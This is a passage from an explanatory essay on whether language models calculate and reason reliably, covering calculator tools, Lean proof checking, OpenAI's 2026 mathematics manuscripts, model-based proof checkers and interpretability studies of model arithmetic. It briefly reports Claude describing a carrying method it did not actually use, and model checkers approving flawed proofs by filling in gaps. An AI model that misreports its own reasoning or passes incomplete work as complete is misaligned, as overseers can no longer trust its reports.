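A test like this works well for moderate error rates but not for extremely low ones. When Meyerson and colleagues tested 10,000 randomly chosen steps before their long run, they had less than a 1% chance of including step 10,241. Butler and Finelli of NASA came to a similar conclusion about N-version programming in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that at the reliability life-critical software needs, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail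 independently.

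## The view that ordinary programs should calculate and check

A pocket calculator multiplies 127 by 82 correctly on the first attempt, so many engineers see little point in running a language model several times and taking the most common answer. They would have the model decide what to calculate and an ordinary program do the calculation. For search tasks, such as finding a proof, the model would propose answers and a program would check them. Users would then rely on a program that people can read, test and sometimes prove correct.

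Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, give this arrangement a theoretical basis. They call the model a statistical proposer and the program a deductive verifier. Let Prf(*p*, σ) be 1 if the text *p* is a proof of the statement σ in a given formal system, and 0 if it isn't. A program can calculate this for any *p* and σ, because it only has to check each step of a finite text against fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on how the model produced *p*, so even if the model guessed at random and rarely produced a proof, the verifier would accept only real proofs.

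With a verifier, a bad proposal leads to a missing answer instead of a wrong one. A rejected proof doesn't show that the statement is false, and the model may never find a proof that passes. A missing answer is better when a wrong one would do serious harm, but it doesn't help someone who has a deadline.

Kim and Kang apply the same argument to code, where it is weaker. Their second function is 1 if a given program, run on a given input, returns a given output within a set number of steps, so it checks only one input at a time. Java's faulty binary search would have passed every such test on lists of up to a billion entries.

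### The four steps of a tool call

Suppose a customer asks for the final price of an $80 item with 15% off and then 8% tax. The discount brings the price down to $68, the tax on $68 is $5.44, and the total is $73.44.

A model uses a calculator by making a tool call, a request in a fixed format that an ordinary program can recognise. When the software running the model detects a tool call in the model's text, it pauses the model, runs the calculation, adds the result to the text and lets the model continue.

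| Step | In the example | What carries it out | Exact or learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to call | Starting a request instead of writing a total | The model | Learned |
| Writing the expression | 80 × (1 − 0.15) × (1 + 0.08) | The model | Learned |
| Running it | 73.44 | The calculator | Exact, apart from rounding and bugs |
| Copying the result | "The total is $73.44" | The model | Learned |

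Suppose the model writes 80 × (1 − 0.15 + 0.08) instead. The calculator correctly returns 74.40, but the expression is wrong. It charges tax on the full $80 instead of the discounted price, so the tax is $6.40 rather than $5.44, and the customer sees a total that is 96 cents too high.

The same expression could be right for another purchase, because some US states tax the full price when the discount comes from a manufacturer's coupon. The calculator receives only the expression, so it returns 74.40 in both cases, and repeating the calculation can't reveal the mistake.

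### What remains when a program does the arithmetic

Bie and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without the ability to run code. They gave it 100 random sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Without code, the accuracy of Gemini and every other model they tested fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer. With code, Gemini usually wrote a short Python script and did much better, but it still made some errors. In these cases it either hadn't run any code or had copied the result incorrectly. Python adds whole numbers of any length exactly, so the errors came from the model.

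A model can make mistakes when it copies a long answer from a calculator. If it copied each digit correctly 99.99% of the time and its errors were independent, about 1% of its 100-digit answers would contain a mistake. Developers can use ordinary code to avoid errors in both calculation and copying, by requiring a tool call for every sum and showing the user the calculator's output directly. The model would then be responsible only for the expression it sends to the calculator.

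Writing the right expression can be the hard part. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, studied this with Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine three or four numbers to reach a target, using each exactly once. They classified a model's wrong answers as containing calculation errors, planning errors (the final expression doesn't give the target), or both. Calculation errors were frequent with both three and four numbers, while planning errors were much more common with four than with three.

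The researchers then trained versions of the model with and without a calculator and tested them on 1,024 new puzzles. Some versions learned only from worked examples, while others then had further training that rewarded correct final answers.

| Training | Solved on one attempt, no calculator | Solved on one attempt, with calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 26.4% | 35.8% |
| Worked examples, then rewards | 50.6% | 56.6% |

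The calculator may not account for all of the improvement. Xu and Wang corrected arithmetic mistakes in the original examples when making those for the calculator version, so that version also had better examples to learn from.

A different reward method raised the calculator version's score to 66.0%. But no method solved more than 76.7% of the puzzles, even with sixteen attempts at each. The model can use a calculator to check whether an expression hits the target, but not to choose which expression to try next.

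The goal of one puzzle was to make 44 from the numbers 99, 11, 46 and 48. The version without a calculator failed in all sixteen attempts. In one of them, it correctly calculated that 99 − 48 is 51, that 51 − 11 is 40 and that 40 + 46 is 86. It noted that 86 was too far from 44, but later gave 99 − 48 − 11 + 46 as its answer. The version with a calculator succeeded in four of its sixteen attempts. In one of those four, it found (99 − 11) / (48 − 46) and used the calculator only to confirm that the result was 44.

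Training also affected whether the model used the calculator. With the first reward method, average calls per answer rose from below one to about one, although the reward depended only on the final answer.

Bie and colleagues accept that tools can probably fix the arithmetic errors they found. But they argue that developers can't anticipate all of a model's weaknesses, and that adding a remedy for each one as it turns up won't produce a reliable general-purpose system. This is a fair objection to relying on tools for everything, but it matters less for arithmetic, where the weakness is well known and the remedy is easy to apply.

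### What Microsoft advised Excel users

Microsoft gave its customers similar advice about Excel's COPILOT function, which put a language model's answer directly into a spreadsheet cell and was offered only to preview users. An earlier version of Microsoft's support page, *COPILOT Function*, told users to avoid it for numerical calculations and to use ordinary formulas such as SUM for "any task requiring accuracy or reproducibility". According to ITPro's *Microsoft touts new Copilot features in Excel*, the company also advised against using it for tasks with legal or regulatory implications.

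Some people used Excel's Copilot function for sums anyway. Office Watch's *Excel’s Copilot() Function Can Be Dangerous in the Wrong Hands* confirmed a case in which a request to "sum the numbers above" returned 15, an answer the reviewers struggled to explain. Adding "all" to the request gave a very different result.

Microsoft withdrew Excel's COPILOT function on 14 September 2026. Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* reports that the company gave no technical reason, so the withdrawal is not evidence that wrong sums were the cause. Old results stay in workbooks until their cells recalculate, and then Excel shows an error. Microsoft now directs users to a Copilot side panel, and its examples of what the panel can do are summarizing, classifying and looking things up.

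### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant does for logic what a calculator does for arithmetic. The proof assistant AI companies use most is Lean. A person or a model writes a statement and a proof in Lean's formal language, often using commands that fill in routine steps. Lean expands the proof until every step is explicit and passes it to the kernel, a small part of the program that accepts or rejects it. Even large, buggy commands don't put the result at risk, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

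In Lean, the statement "every bird has feathers" works like a function that takes an animal and a proof that it is a bird, and returns a proof that the animal has feathers. To prove that penguins have feathers, one gives this function a penguin and a proof that penguins are birds. Lean's kernel checks that each input is of the required kind and that the output matches the statement.

The same check stops the faulty argument "some birds swim, penguins are birds, so penguins swim". A proof that some birds swim provides one bird that swims, but does not show that it is a penguin. None of the kernel's rules can turn this into a proof that penguins swim, so the kernel rejects any attempt.

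The kernel can also do arithmetic. Given the equation 127 × 82 = 10,414, it calculates the left side and accepts the equation because the two sides match. It rejects the equation if the right side is changed to 10,314.

When a proof checker accepts a file, the statement, exactly as the file expresses it, follows from the axioms and definitions the file uses. This holds for every case of the statement, even if there are infinitely many, but acceptance can still mislead people in three ways.

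**The statement may not mean what its readers think.** In Lean, the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) have no negatives, so 2 − 5 is 0. If someone declares an account balance to be a natural number, Lean will accept a proof that the balance never falls below zero, whatever the customer spends. It will also accept that 80 × (1 − 0.15 + 0.08) = 74.40, which is correct arithmetic but the wrong price for the item.

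A related problem arose with one of the best-known AI proofs, OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI released the solution in September 2026 as a written paper and a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed in October that the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper. Hansen believes that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem may well be true, but Lean's acceptance of the code does not establish that the paper's argument is correct.

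**The file may contain unsafe additions.** Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof, with only a warning, so that users can leave gaps while they work. Users can also add their own axioms. Someone who added the axiom 1 = 2 could prove anything, including the false claim that 127 × 82 is 10,314.

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on open problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the model that found the solutions also wrote the Lean proofs. Quartz reported that the files contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and concluded that Lean had verified every step. But a file without "sorry" could still rely on an added axiom. A better test is Lean's command for listing every axiom a theorem depends on, which also exposes a hidden "sorry".

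**The kernel may have a bug.** Kernels are small, but the people who write them sometimes make mistakes. In 2020, researchers working on Coq, another proof assistant, wrote that people had found about one critical bug a year in it. Most such bugs affect only unusual proofs, and a second kernel written by different programmers can recheck an important result. Two kernels could share a mistake, as Knight and Leveson's student programs did, but a false theorem would pass both only if its proof relied on that mistake.

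A misstatement is the hardest of the three problems to rule out. A command can list the axioms and another kernel can repeat the check, but someone who understands the subject has to read the statement and its definitions. Reading these is usually far less work than reading the whole proof.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors.

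A day later, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that the mistake invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised fourteen more, in part to repair proofs and correct claims. A wrong sign is easy for a human reader to miss, but a kernel would reject any step that depended on it.

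These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that is not an estimate of the error rate, because nobody could have checked the whole collection in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most worried about the results without a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He considered seven of them relevant, and Lean had verified only one.

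Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. This would have taken the company little effort, and mathematicians could have started with results whose logic they didn't need to check. They would still have had to judge whether each formal statement matched the corresponding claim in the manuscript.

### When another model does the checking

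Many developers use a second language model to check proofs written in ordinary language. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works by comparing six models' verdicts with those of human experts on AI-written solutions to Mathematical Olympiad-level problems. They measured each model's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs it accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects, so tossing a coin would score 50%.

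The scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small published model, to 87.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Suppose that a checker is right 87.7% of the time on correct proofs and equally often on flawed ones, and that it judges 1,000 proofs:

| | 100 of the 1,000 are flawed | 500 of the 1,000 are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs accepted | 789 | 439 |
| Flawed proofs accepted | 12 | 62 |
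| Share of accepted proofs that are flawed | 1.5% | 12.3% |
| Correct proofs rejected | 111 | 62 |

When a model checks proofs, the share of accepted proofs that are flawed depends on how many flawed ones it receives, so a checker that works well on a strong model's proofs may be nearly useless on a weak model's. A Lean kernel without bugs would accept no flawed proofs from either model.

A model's verdict on a proof can also depend on the wording of the prompt. A prompt that called for strict step-by-step grading made the models reject many correct proofs and reduced GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%. The smaller models, by contrast, more often accepted flawed proofs. Sometimes the model repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it, and sometimes it filled in a missing argument itself and then passed the proof as complete.

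Naik and colleagues improved the results by combining twelve verdicts from eight prompts and accepting a proof only if at least eight verdicts were favourable. On one of the three test sets, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. The share of proofs on which three repeated runs agreed rose from 76.8% to 92.0%.

Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked ChatGPT about one of OpenAI's October results. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, GPT-5.6 Sol replied that the result was a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. The model might have been right, or it might have rejected a correct proof because the claim was so surprising. Without a formal proof, an expert would have to check.

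The big advantage of model checkers is that they can read the proofs people actually write. Translating such a proof into Lean can fail or change its meaning, and Naik and colleagues note that current methods still struggle with the breadth and ambiguity of ordinary language. A model is therefore reasonable for choosing which proofs to examine first, but it is a poor substitute for a kernel when someone needs to be sure.

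### Tasks without a formal checker

Formal checking requires a precise statement of what counts as a right answer, which sums, equations, logic puzzles and formal proofs have. The check also has to cover the whole question. In Sato's colouring problem, GPT-5.2 answered three colours when two were enough. A program that checked only whether linked points had different colours would accept a valid colouring with three, without checking whether fewer would do.

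Questions about the world have no such checker. Kim and Kang point out that if a model puts the chance of rain at 50% and it rains, the true probability could still have been 30% or 90%. They would instead require a derivation from recorded data, but they show that this is possible in only one case, which assumes a complete record of everything people have said or written over some period. No real system has that. The same difficulty affects diagnoses, legal judgments and most statements about history, where a program can check the arithmetic but not the facts that go into it.

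Programs can't yet check all of mathematics either, because someone must first define the relevant objects in formal language, and some fields have few such definitions. But the range of mathematics they can check is growing quickly. In February 2026, OpenAI presented attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and said that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By August its model was writing Lean proofs of its own results. OpenAI said the model took 88 hours to find its Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. If formalising a proof usually takes so much less time than finding it, companies will have little excuse for publishing proofs that haven't been formally checked.

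Companies also have to let other people run the check. In late October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Outsiders couldn't verify the 1,147-page proof because OpenAI withheld it while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

Software outside mathematics would need more written specifications, which are often harder to produce than the code. For everyday sums, a simpler improvement is to show users the steps in plain words, for example "$80 less 15% is $68; 8% tax on $68 is $5.44". Most customers could then notice if the model had taxed the wrong amount. A shop could also ask for the price, the discount and the tax rate in separate boxes and calculate the total without a language model, but customers could then not ask in their own words.

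## Whether models carry out the rules of arithmetic and logic or approximate their results

A model that adds two prices without a calculator uses whatever method it learned in training. If it learned a procedure such as long addition, the method should work on numbers that never appeared in training. An approximation works only near the examples it was fitted to. For instance, 20*x* − 100 is a good approximation to *x*² near 10. It is exact at 10 and gives 120 instead of 121 at 11, but at 20 it gives 300 instead of 400.

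All four views depend on whether models learn procedures or approximations. People who expect a language model to be as reliable as its hardware implicitly assume that its weights contain a procedure. Supporters of exact training think that lowering the average error tends to produce approximations. Voting can remove occasional slips in a procedure, but if an approximation is off for some pair of numbers, most runs will probably be wrong in the same way. The case for calculators is weaker if a model can already do long addition correctly.

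### How models fail at long addition

In February 2026 Bie and colleagues tested six models without tools: Google's Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Each model got 10,000 random sums, 100 for each length up to 100 digits. Most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Accuracy declined unevenly as the numbers grew, and models sometimes did better on longer numbers.

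Most errors were of two types. In one, misalignment, the model adds digits from different columns. For example, the answer to 12 + 34 is 46, but shifting the 12 one place to the left gives 120 + 34 = 154. To find such errors in long sums, the researchers shifted one number by up to ten places and checked whether the first six digits of the model's answer matched those of the shifted sum. A random answer would pass this check about once in 50,000 tries.

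A close carry error involves a column that adds up to 9 or 10, including any carry from the right. In 10 + 19, the units add up to 9, so there is nothing to carry and the answer is 29. A model that carries anyway starts its answer with a 3. In 11 + 19, the units add up to 10, and a model that doesn't carry writes 20 instead of 30.

| Model | Share of errors that were of these two types | Usual shift in misaligned sums | Digits per token |
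|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 place | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | 3 places | up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 3 places | up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | varied, in both directions | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 place | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 place | 1 |

Claude's errors were mostly close carries, while GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were mostly misalignments. Some models also produced runaway answers, a few of them thousands of digits long.

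Misalignment is systematic because it depends on how a model splits numbers into tokens. When they misaligned a number, all the models except GPT-5 usually shifted it by the length of one full token. In all three models with tokens of up to three digits, the misalignment rate rose and fell in a three-digit cycle as the numbers got longer. Someone who knows how a model splits numbers can partly predict which lengths it is more likely to misalign.

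Errors at close carries look random, but only in the sense that they are spread evenly along the number. A model could still make the same mistake every time it gets the same sum. Bie and colleagues compared the errors with a simple model in which every close carry has the same chance of going wrong, whatever happened at the others. They selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and counted how many close carries each model got right before its first mistake. The counts often matched the simple model, especially for Gemma 3, although several models made fewer mistakes at the last close carry.

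These errors look like slips in long addition, but approximation could also cause them. The first digit of 148 + 251 depends on whether 48 + 51 reaches 100. The sum is 99, so a model that estimated it slightly too high would start its answer with 4 instead of 3. In 148 + 211, the last two digits of each number add up to only 59, so the same small error would not change the first digit. According to Bolton, Tilaye and Day's *Close enough?* (2026), a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year found this pattern in ten-digit addition, where errors were common when the amount to carry was close to a boundary and rare otherwise.

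In Bie and colleagues' results, carry errors were much more common in columns that added up to 9 or 10 than at any other total. A person who applied the carrying rule carelessly would probably forget to carry at 15 about as often as at 10, so this pattern suggests approximation, though it doesn't prove it.

### What happens inside a model during a short sum

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for more direct evidence in the numbers a model calculates on the way to its answer. They tested four models, including Llama 3 8B, on short problems such as 226 − 68. To find which parts of a model affect the result, they ran a problem, replaced part of the internal calculation with the values from a different problem, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. In each of the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons (single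 numbers that are high for some inputs and low for others), or 1.5% of the layer's total, were enough to get most problems right.

Many of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the tokens in that range. A single rule like this can't give the answer, but several together can. In an invented example, three rules apply to 226 − 68. One raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another raises those from 140 to 160, and a third raises those that end in 8. Only the correct answer, 158, fits all three.

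When the researchers switched off all the neurons that followed one type of rule, accuracy on the problems that rule type applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and usually fell less on other problems. This is good evidence that the model uses the rules. The researchers also compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had, if anything, more matching rules, but together those rules raised the score of the right answer slightly less.

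Nikankin and colleagues defined the types of rule themselves, so they may have missed methods that people don't easily recognise. The models they studied also represent a three-digit number as one token, and they acknowledge that models that use a separate token for each digit might calculate differently.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found something closer to a single procedure. They studied Llama 3.1 8B as well as GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Nikankin and colleagues had also used. These models represent a number partly as a position on several circles, like the hand of a clock. On a circle with ten marks, 36 points to 6. Turning the hand by another 59 marks takes it to 5, the last digit of 95. The models also use circles with 2, 5 and 100 marks, and a straight line for the number's size. On a circle with *T* marks, the number *a* has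 the angle 2π*a*/*T*, so adding two numbers means adding their angles.

In GPT-J, a few parts copy the positions of both numbers to the last token. Later layers combine them into the position of the sum, and the final layers turn this into scores for the possible answers. To test the theory, the researchers replaced the model's internal values for a number with values calculated from the circles and the line. The calculated values raised the right answer's score almost as much as the real ones did. But the researchers couldn't isolate the addition itself, the step that combines the two positions into one.

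Adding angles gives the right answer for every pair of numbers if the angles are accurate. But on the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was right only 80.5% of the time, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. Finding a sound method inside a model therefore doesn't show that its answers are reliable. The errors may come from slightly inaccurate angles or from interference by other parts of the model.

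Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit exactly. If the estimate is 92, the closest number ending in 5 is 95, which is correct. This method works whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. But if the estimate is 89, the closest number ending in 5 is 85, which is 10 too low. GPT-5.2's answer of 10,314 for 127 × 82 was too low by exactly 100, so its last two digits were right. A similar method could explain that error, although nobody outside OpenAI can trace the calculation.

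When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, which was not the method it had used. A model's own explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it calculates.

Anthropic's researchers did the tracing in a "replacement model", which imitates Claude with parts that are easier to interpret. They then altered parts of Claude itself to check their findings. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model did. The method can show that a mechanism operates in a particular case, but not that the model uses it for every sum.

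The three accounts are partly compatible. A circle with ten marks provides the last digit, and a neuron that favours results from 150 to 180 provides a rough size. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the models may use rotation alongside other methods. A rough estimate and an exact remainder together give the correct sum if the estimate is close enough, but the models whose accuracy they measured still got at least 2% of two-digit sums wrong. All this evidence comes from short calculations by models released before 2025, so it doesn't show how the newest models add.

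### Training a network to multiply

Multiplication is harder because each digit of the answer can depend on many digits of both numbers. One way to organise the work is to go through the answer from right to left and keep a running value for each column, which is the sum of its digit products plus the carry. For 127 × 82, this gives:

| Column | Digit products | Carried in | Running value | Digit written | Carried out |
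|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 2 = 14 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Tens | 2 × 2 + 7 × 8 = 60 | 1 | 61 | 1 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 1 × 2 + 2 × 8 = 18 | 6 | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| Thousands | 1 × 8 = 8 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. The networks wrote the units digit first, which should make carrying easier. With standard training on problems and answers, a two-layer network got about 81% of individual digits right but less than 1% of complete answers. It learned the digits at both ends, but never the four digits from the thousands to the millions. Neither longer training nor a twelve-layer network helped.

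The researchers then tried a method called implicit chain of thought. The training examples at first contained all the written working. They removed eight more tokens of it at each stage until only the problem and the answer remained. A two-layer network trained this way answered all 1,000 test problems correctly without writing any working.

The successful network learned to store and retrieve intermediate results. Its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored their products at different places in the text. When the network wrote a digit of the answer, its second layer collected the products needed for that column. The researchers could also estimate each column's running value far more accurately from this network's internal numbers than from the failed network's.

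If the network failed because it lacked running values, training it to calculate them should help. Bai and colleagues returned to standard training and added a penalty whenever a simple readout from the second layer differed from the correct running value. The two-layer network then got 99% of the products right, again without written working. This is stronger evidence than reading values from a finished network, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the result changed too.

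The experiment shows that a small transformer can learn a method very much like long multiplication. But people who already knew the method provided the training signal, and the model still got about one answer in a hundred wrong. The experiment covered only four-digit numbers, so it isn't clear whether the model could multiply longer ones.

Their claim that larger networks don't help is also too broad, since they cite an earlier experiment in which a two-billion-parameter model reached 95% after further training on multiplication. According to the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, even state-of-the-art systems fail at four-digit multiplication, but at least one model could do it by April 2026.

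*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the diagnosis. It attributes the difficulty to writing the numbers in a single line, which puts digits that belong together far apart. If the digit products are laid out on a grid, each step needs only nearby values, and the paper claims that a network with 321 parameters is enough. This may be a better design for multiplication, but it builds much of the method into the layout, and a language model has to work with text in a line.

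### Multiplication by newer models

In April 2026 Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), compared newer models. They measured the difficulty of a problem by multiplying its total number of digits by its number of non-zero digits. For 127 × 82 this gives 5 × 5 = 25, and for two four-digit numbers without zeros it gives 8 × 8 = 64. For each model they fitted a curve that relates this measure to accuracy. For typed numbers without zeros, the curves give these estimates:

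| Model | 3 × 3 digits | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 97% | 72% | 8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 98% | 67% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.5% | 68% | 0.6% |

The extra steps that longer numbers require, each of which is another chance to make a mistake, can explain only part of the decline. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine digit products, and two five-digit numbers take 25. If GPT-5.4 had the same small chance of error at every step, an accuracy of 99.5% on the shorter problems would imply about 98.6% on the longer ones. On the curve, accuracy on the longer problems is less than 1%. Either the model's method becomes less accurate as the numbers grow, as an approximation would, or the method needs more computation than the model does before it answers.

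Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better. It made no mistakes on the original problems, which went up to a difficulty of 100, the level of multiplying two five-digit numbers without zeros. But it took over an hour on each set of problems, compared with minutes for the other models, and produced at least ten times as much output. In an extended test, it began to fail at a difficulty of around 360, on problems such as 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970.

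The long outputs suggest that Gemini worked through the problems in writing. If it did so without a calculator, its results are what one would expect from a model that follows a procedure but occasionally slips or loses its place in a very long calculation. Each step may still rest on approximations, because the model produces each written digit with the same kind of internal calculation it uses for a short sum. But those approximations are likely to be good for products such as 7 × 8, which are common in training data.

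In October 2026 Bolton and colleagues studied the errors that small models make when they have to answer immediately. They gave five models 16,991 multiplication problems, including every product of two numbers with one or two digits. Accuracy ranged from 25% to 61%. The wrong answers were often close to the correct ones, and those from Qwen3.5-2B were off by 1.1% on average.

The tens digit showed an unexpected pattern. If errors were random, the wrong digit would have the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one about 44% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits do.

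| Model | Correct answers | Wrong tens digits that were odd or even like the correct digit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

An error of this kind for 127 × 82 would be 10,434 instead of 10,414. Losing a carry of 1 would change the digit by one, making an odd digit even, so this can't be what usually happened in Qwen3.5-2B. The model seems to track the digit's parity better than its exact value. This would fit Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that models represent numbers on circles, one of which has only two positions, for odd and even. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, however, 64% and 85% of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits were off by one, as they would be after a bad estimate or a wrong carry.

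Bolton and colleagues didn't look inside the models, so their explanation is a hypothesis. The pattern also didn't appear in Llama or Gemma, possibly because both got so many answers wrong that they were close to guessing. Models of similar size can evidently make different mistakes on the same problems.

### What networks learn from logic problems

Logic allows a similar test, because the same rules apply however someone chooses the problems. In 2022 Honghua Zhang and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, used problems that consist of facts, rules and a statement that may or may not follow from them. The facts might be that a kettle is hot and full, and the rules that a hot kettle steams and that a full, steaming kettle whistles. To find out whether the kettle whistles, one applies the rules until they produce no new facts.

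The researchers first proved that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, could represent this procedure for a limited number of steps with weights chosen by hand. They then trained BERT on problems from two generators. One picked facts and rules at random and worked out which statements followed. The other first labeled statements true or false and then picked facts and rules to match.

The trained models solved nearly all new problems from their own generator, but on problems from the other generator their accuracy fell sharply, in some cases almost to the level of guessing. A model that had learned to apply the rules would have done well on both. BERT's design allows weights that apply the rules, but training didn't find them.

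The models could exploit the number of rules in a problem. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so in a random collection of problems, those with many rules more often have the answer "yes". Developers can balance the examples to remove one such clue, but there are many others, and Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can remove them all at once. In 2025, György and colleagues found that training a transformer to write out every deduction helped with this problem.

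Also in 2022, Bingbin Liu and colleagues studied how transformers imitate finite automata, which are machines that read symbols one at a time and have a limited number of states. A light switch is an example if 1 means "flip it" and 0 means "leave it alone". If the switch is off at first, it ends up on when the number of 1s is odd. Reading 100 symbols in order takes 100 steps, but a transformer can work out the final state in seven rounds. It can combine neighbouring symbols in pairs, since two flips cancel out, then combine the results in pairs, and so on.

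Liu and colleagues call this a shortcut, and they proved that every finite automaton has one that gives the exact answer up to the length the network was built for. In their experiments, ordinary training found shallow solutions that were almost always right on strings like those in training but often failed on longer strings or strings with an unusual proportion of 1s. A network that counts the 1s and has learned which counts are odd can fail this way on a count that wasn't in its training data.

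GPT-5.2 failed at the same task in January 2026 when it said that 11000 has an odd number of 1s, although the task only requires remembering whether the count so far is odd or even. Written reasoning was off, so the model couldn't write that down after each digit, and the result doesn't show that it would fail if it could.

Recent models can carry out much harder deductions. The Lean proofs that OpenAI published in August 2026 are strong evidence that its model can apply logical rules correctly in long and unfamiliar arguments. They are weaker evidence that it does so consistently, since Lean rejects failed attempts and readers see only the successes. The wrong sign in OpenAI's October manuscripts shows that even a strong model can make an elementary mistake in a long argument.

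### What would show that a model has learned a procedure

The best evidence that a model follows a procedure would be a correct prediction of how its answer changes when somebody alters a step in the calculation. When long multiplication is used to multiply 127 by 82, the running value in the tens column is 61, so 6 is carried. Suppose a researcher finds where a model stores this value and changes it to 71. The procedure would then carry 7, the hundreds column would come to 25 instead of 24, and the answer would change from 10,414 to 10,514. If the model gave this answer, and similar changes had the predicted effects in other columns and other problems, it would be hard to deny that the model was doing long multiplication.

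The predictions would also have to hold for numbers longer than any in training, and for hard cases such as long carries. Otherwise the model might use the procedure for some problems and approximate rules for the rest. Bai and colleagues came close to showing this with their four-digit network, because they could read its running values and showed that training on these values made it succeed. Papazov and colleagues went further in 2026 by reducing small networks to tables they could prove correct, although they had to assume that each network always behaves like its table. None of these studies did the same for a large language model.

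When a model writes out its working, a simpler test is to change an intermediate result in the text and let the model continue. For 127 × 82, the partial products are 10,160 and 254. If the 254 is changed to 264, a model that adds what it has written should answer 10,424. If it still answers 10,414, it has either detected the change or found the answer in some other way, and the written steps are not a reliable guide to how it calculates.

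## What a record without errors establishes

Nobody has traced a large language model's multiplication closely enough to know which products it will get right. People therefore judge the model by its record, and sometimes they mistakenly use the record of the chips that run it. Those chips have produced almost no wrong results for years, but that is not evidence about the model's arithmetic. Tests in which the model itself made no errors are evidence, but they support a weaker conclusion than many people expect.

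### The machine's record and the model's answers

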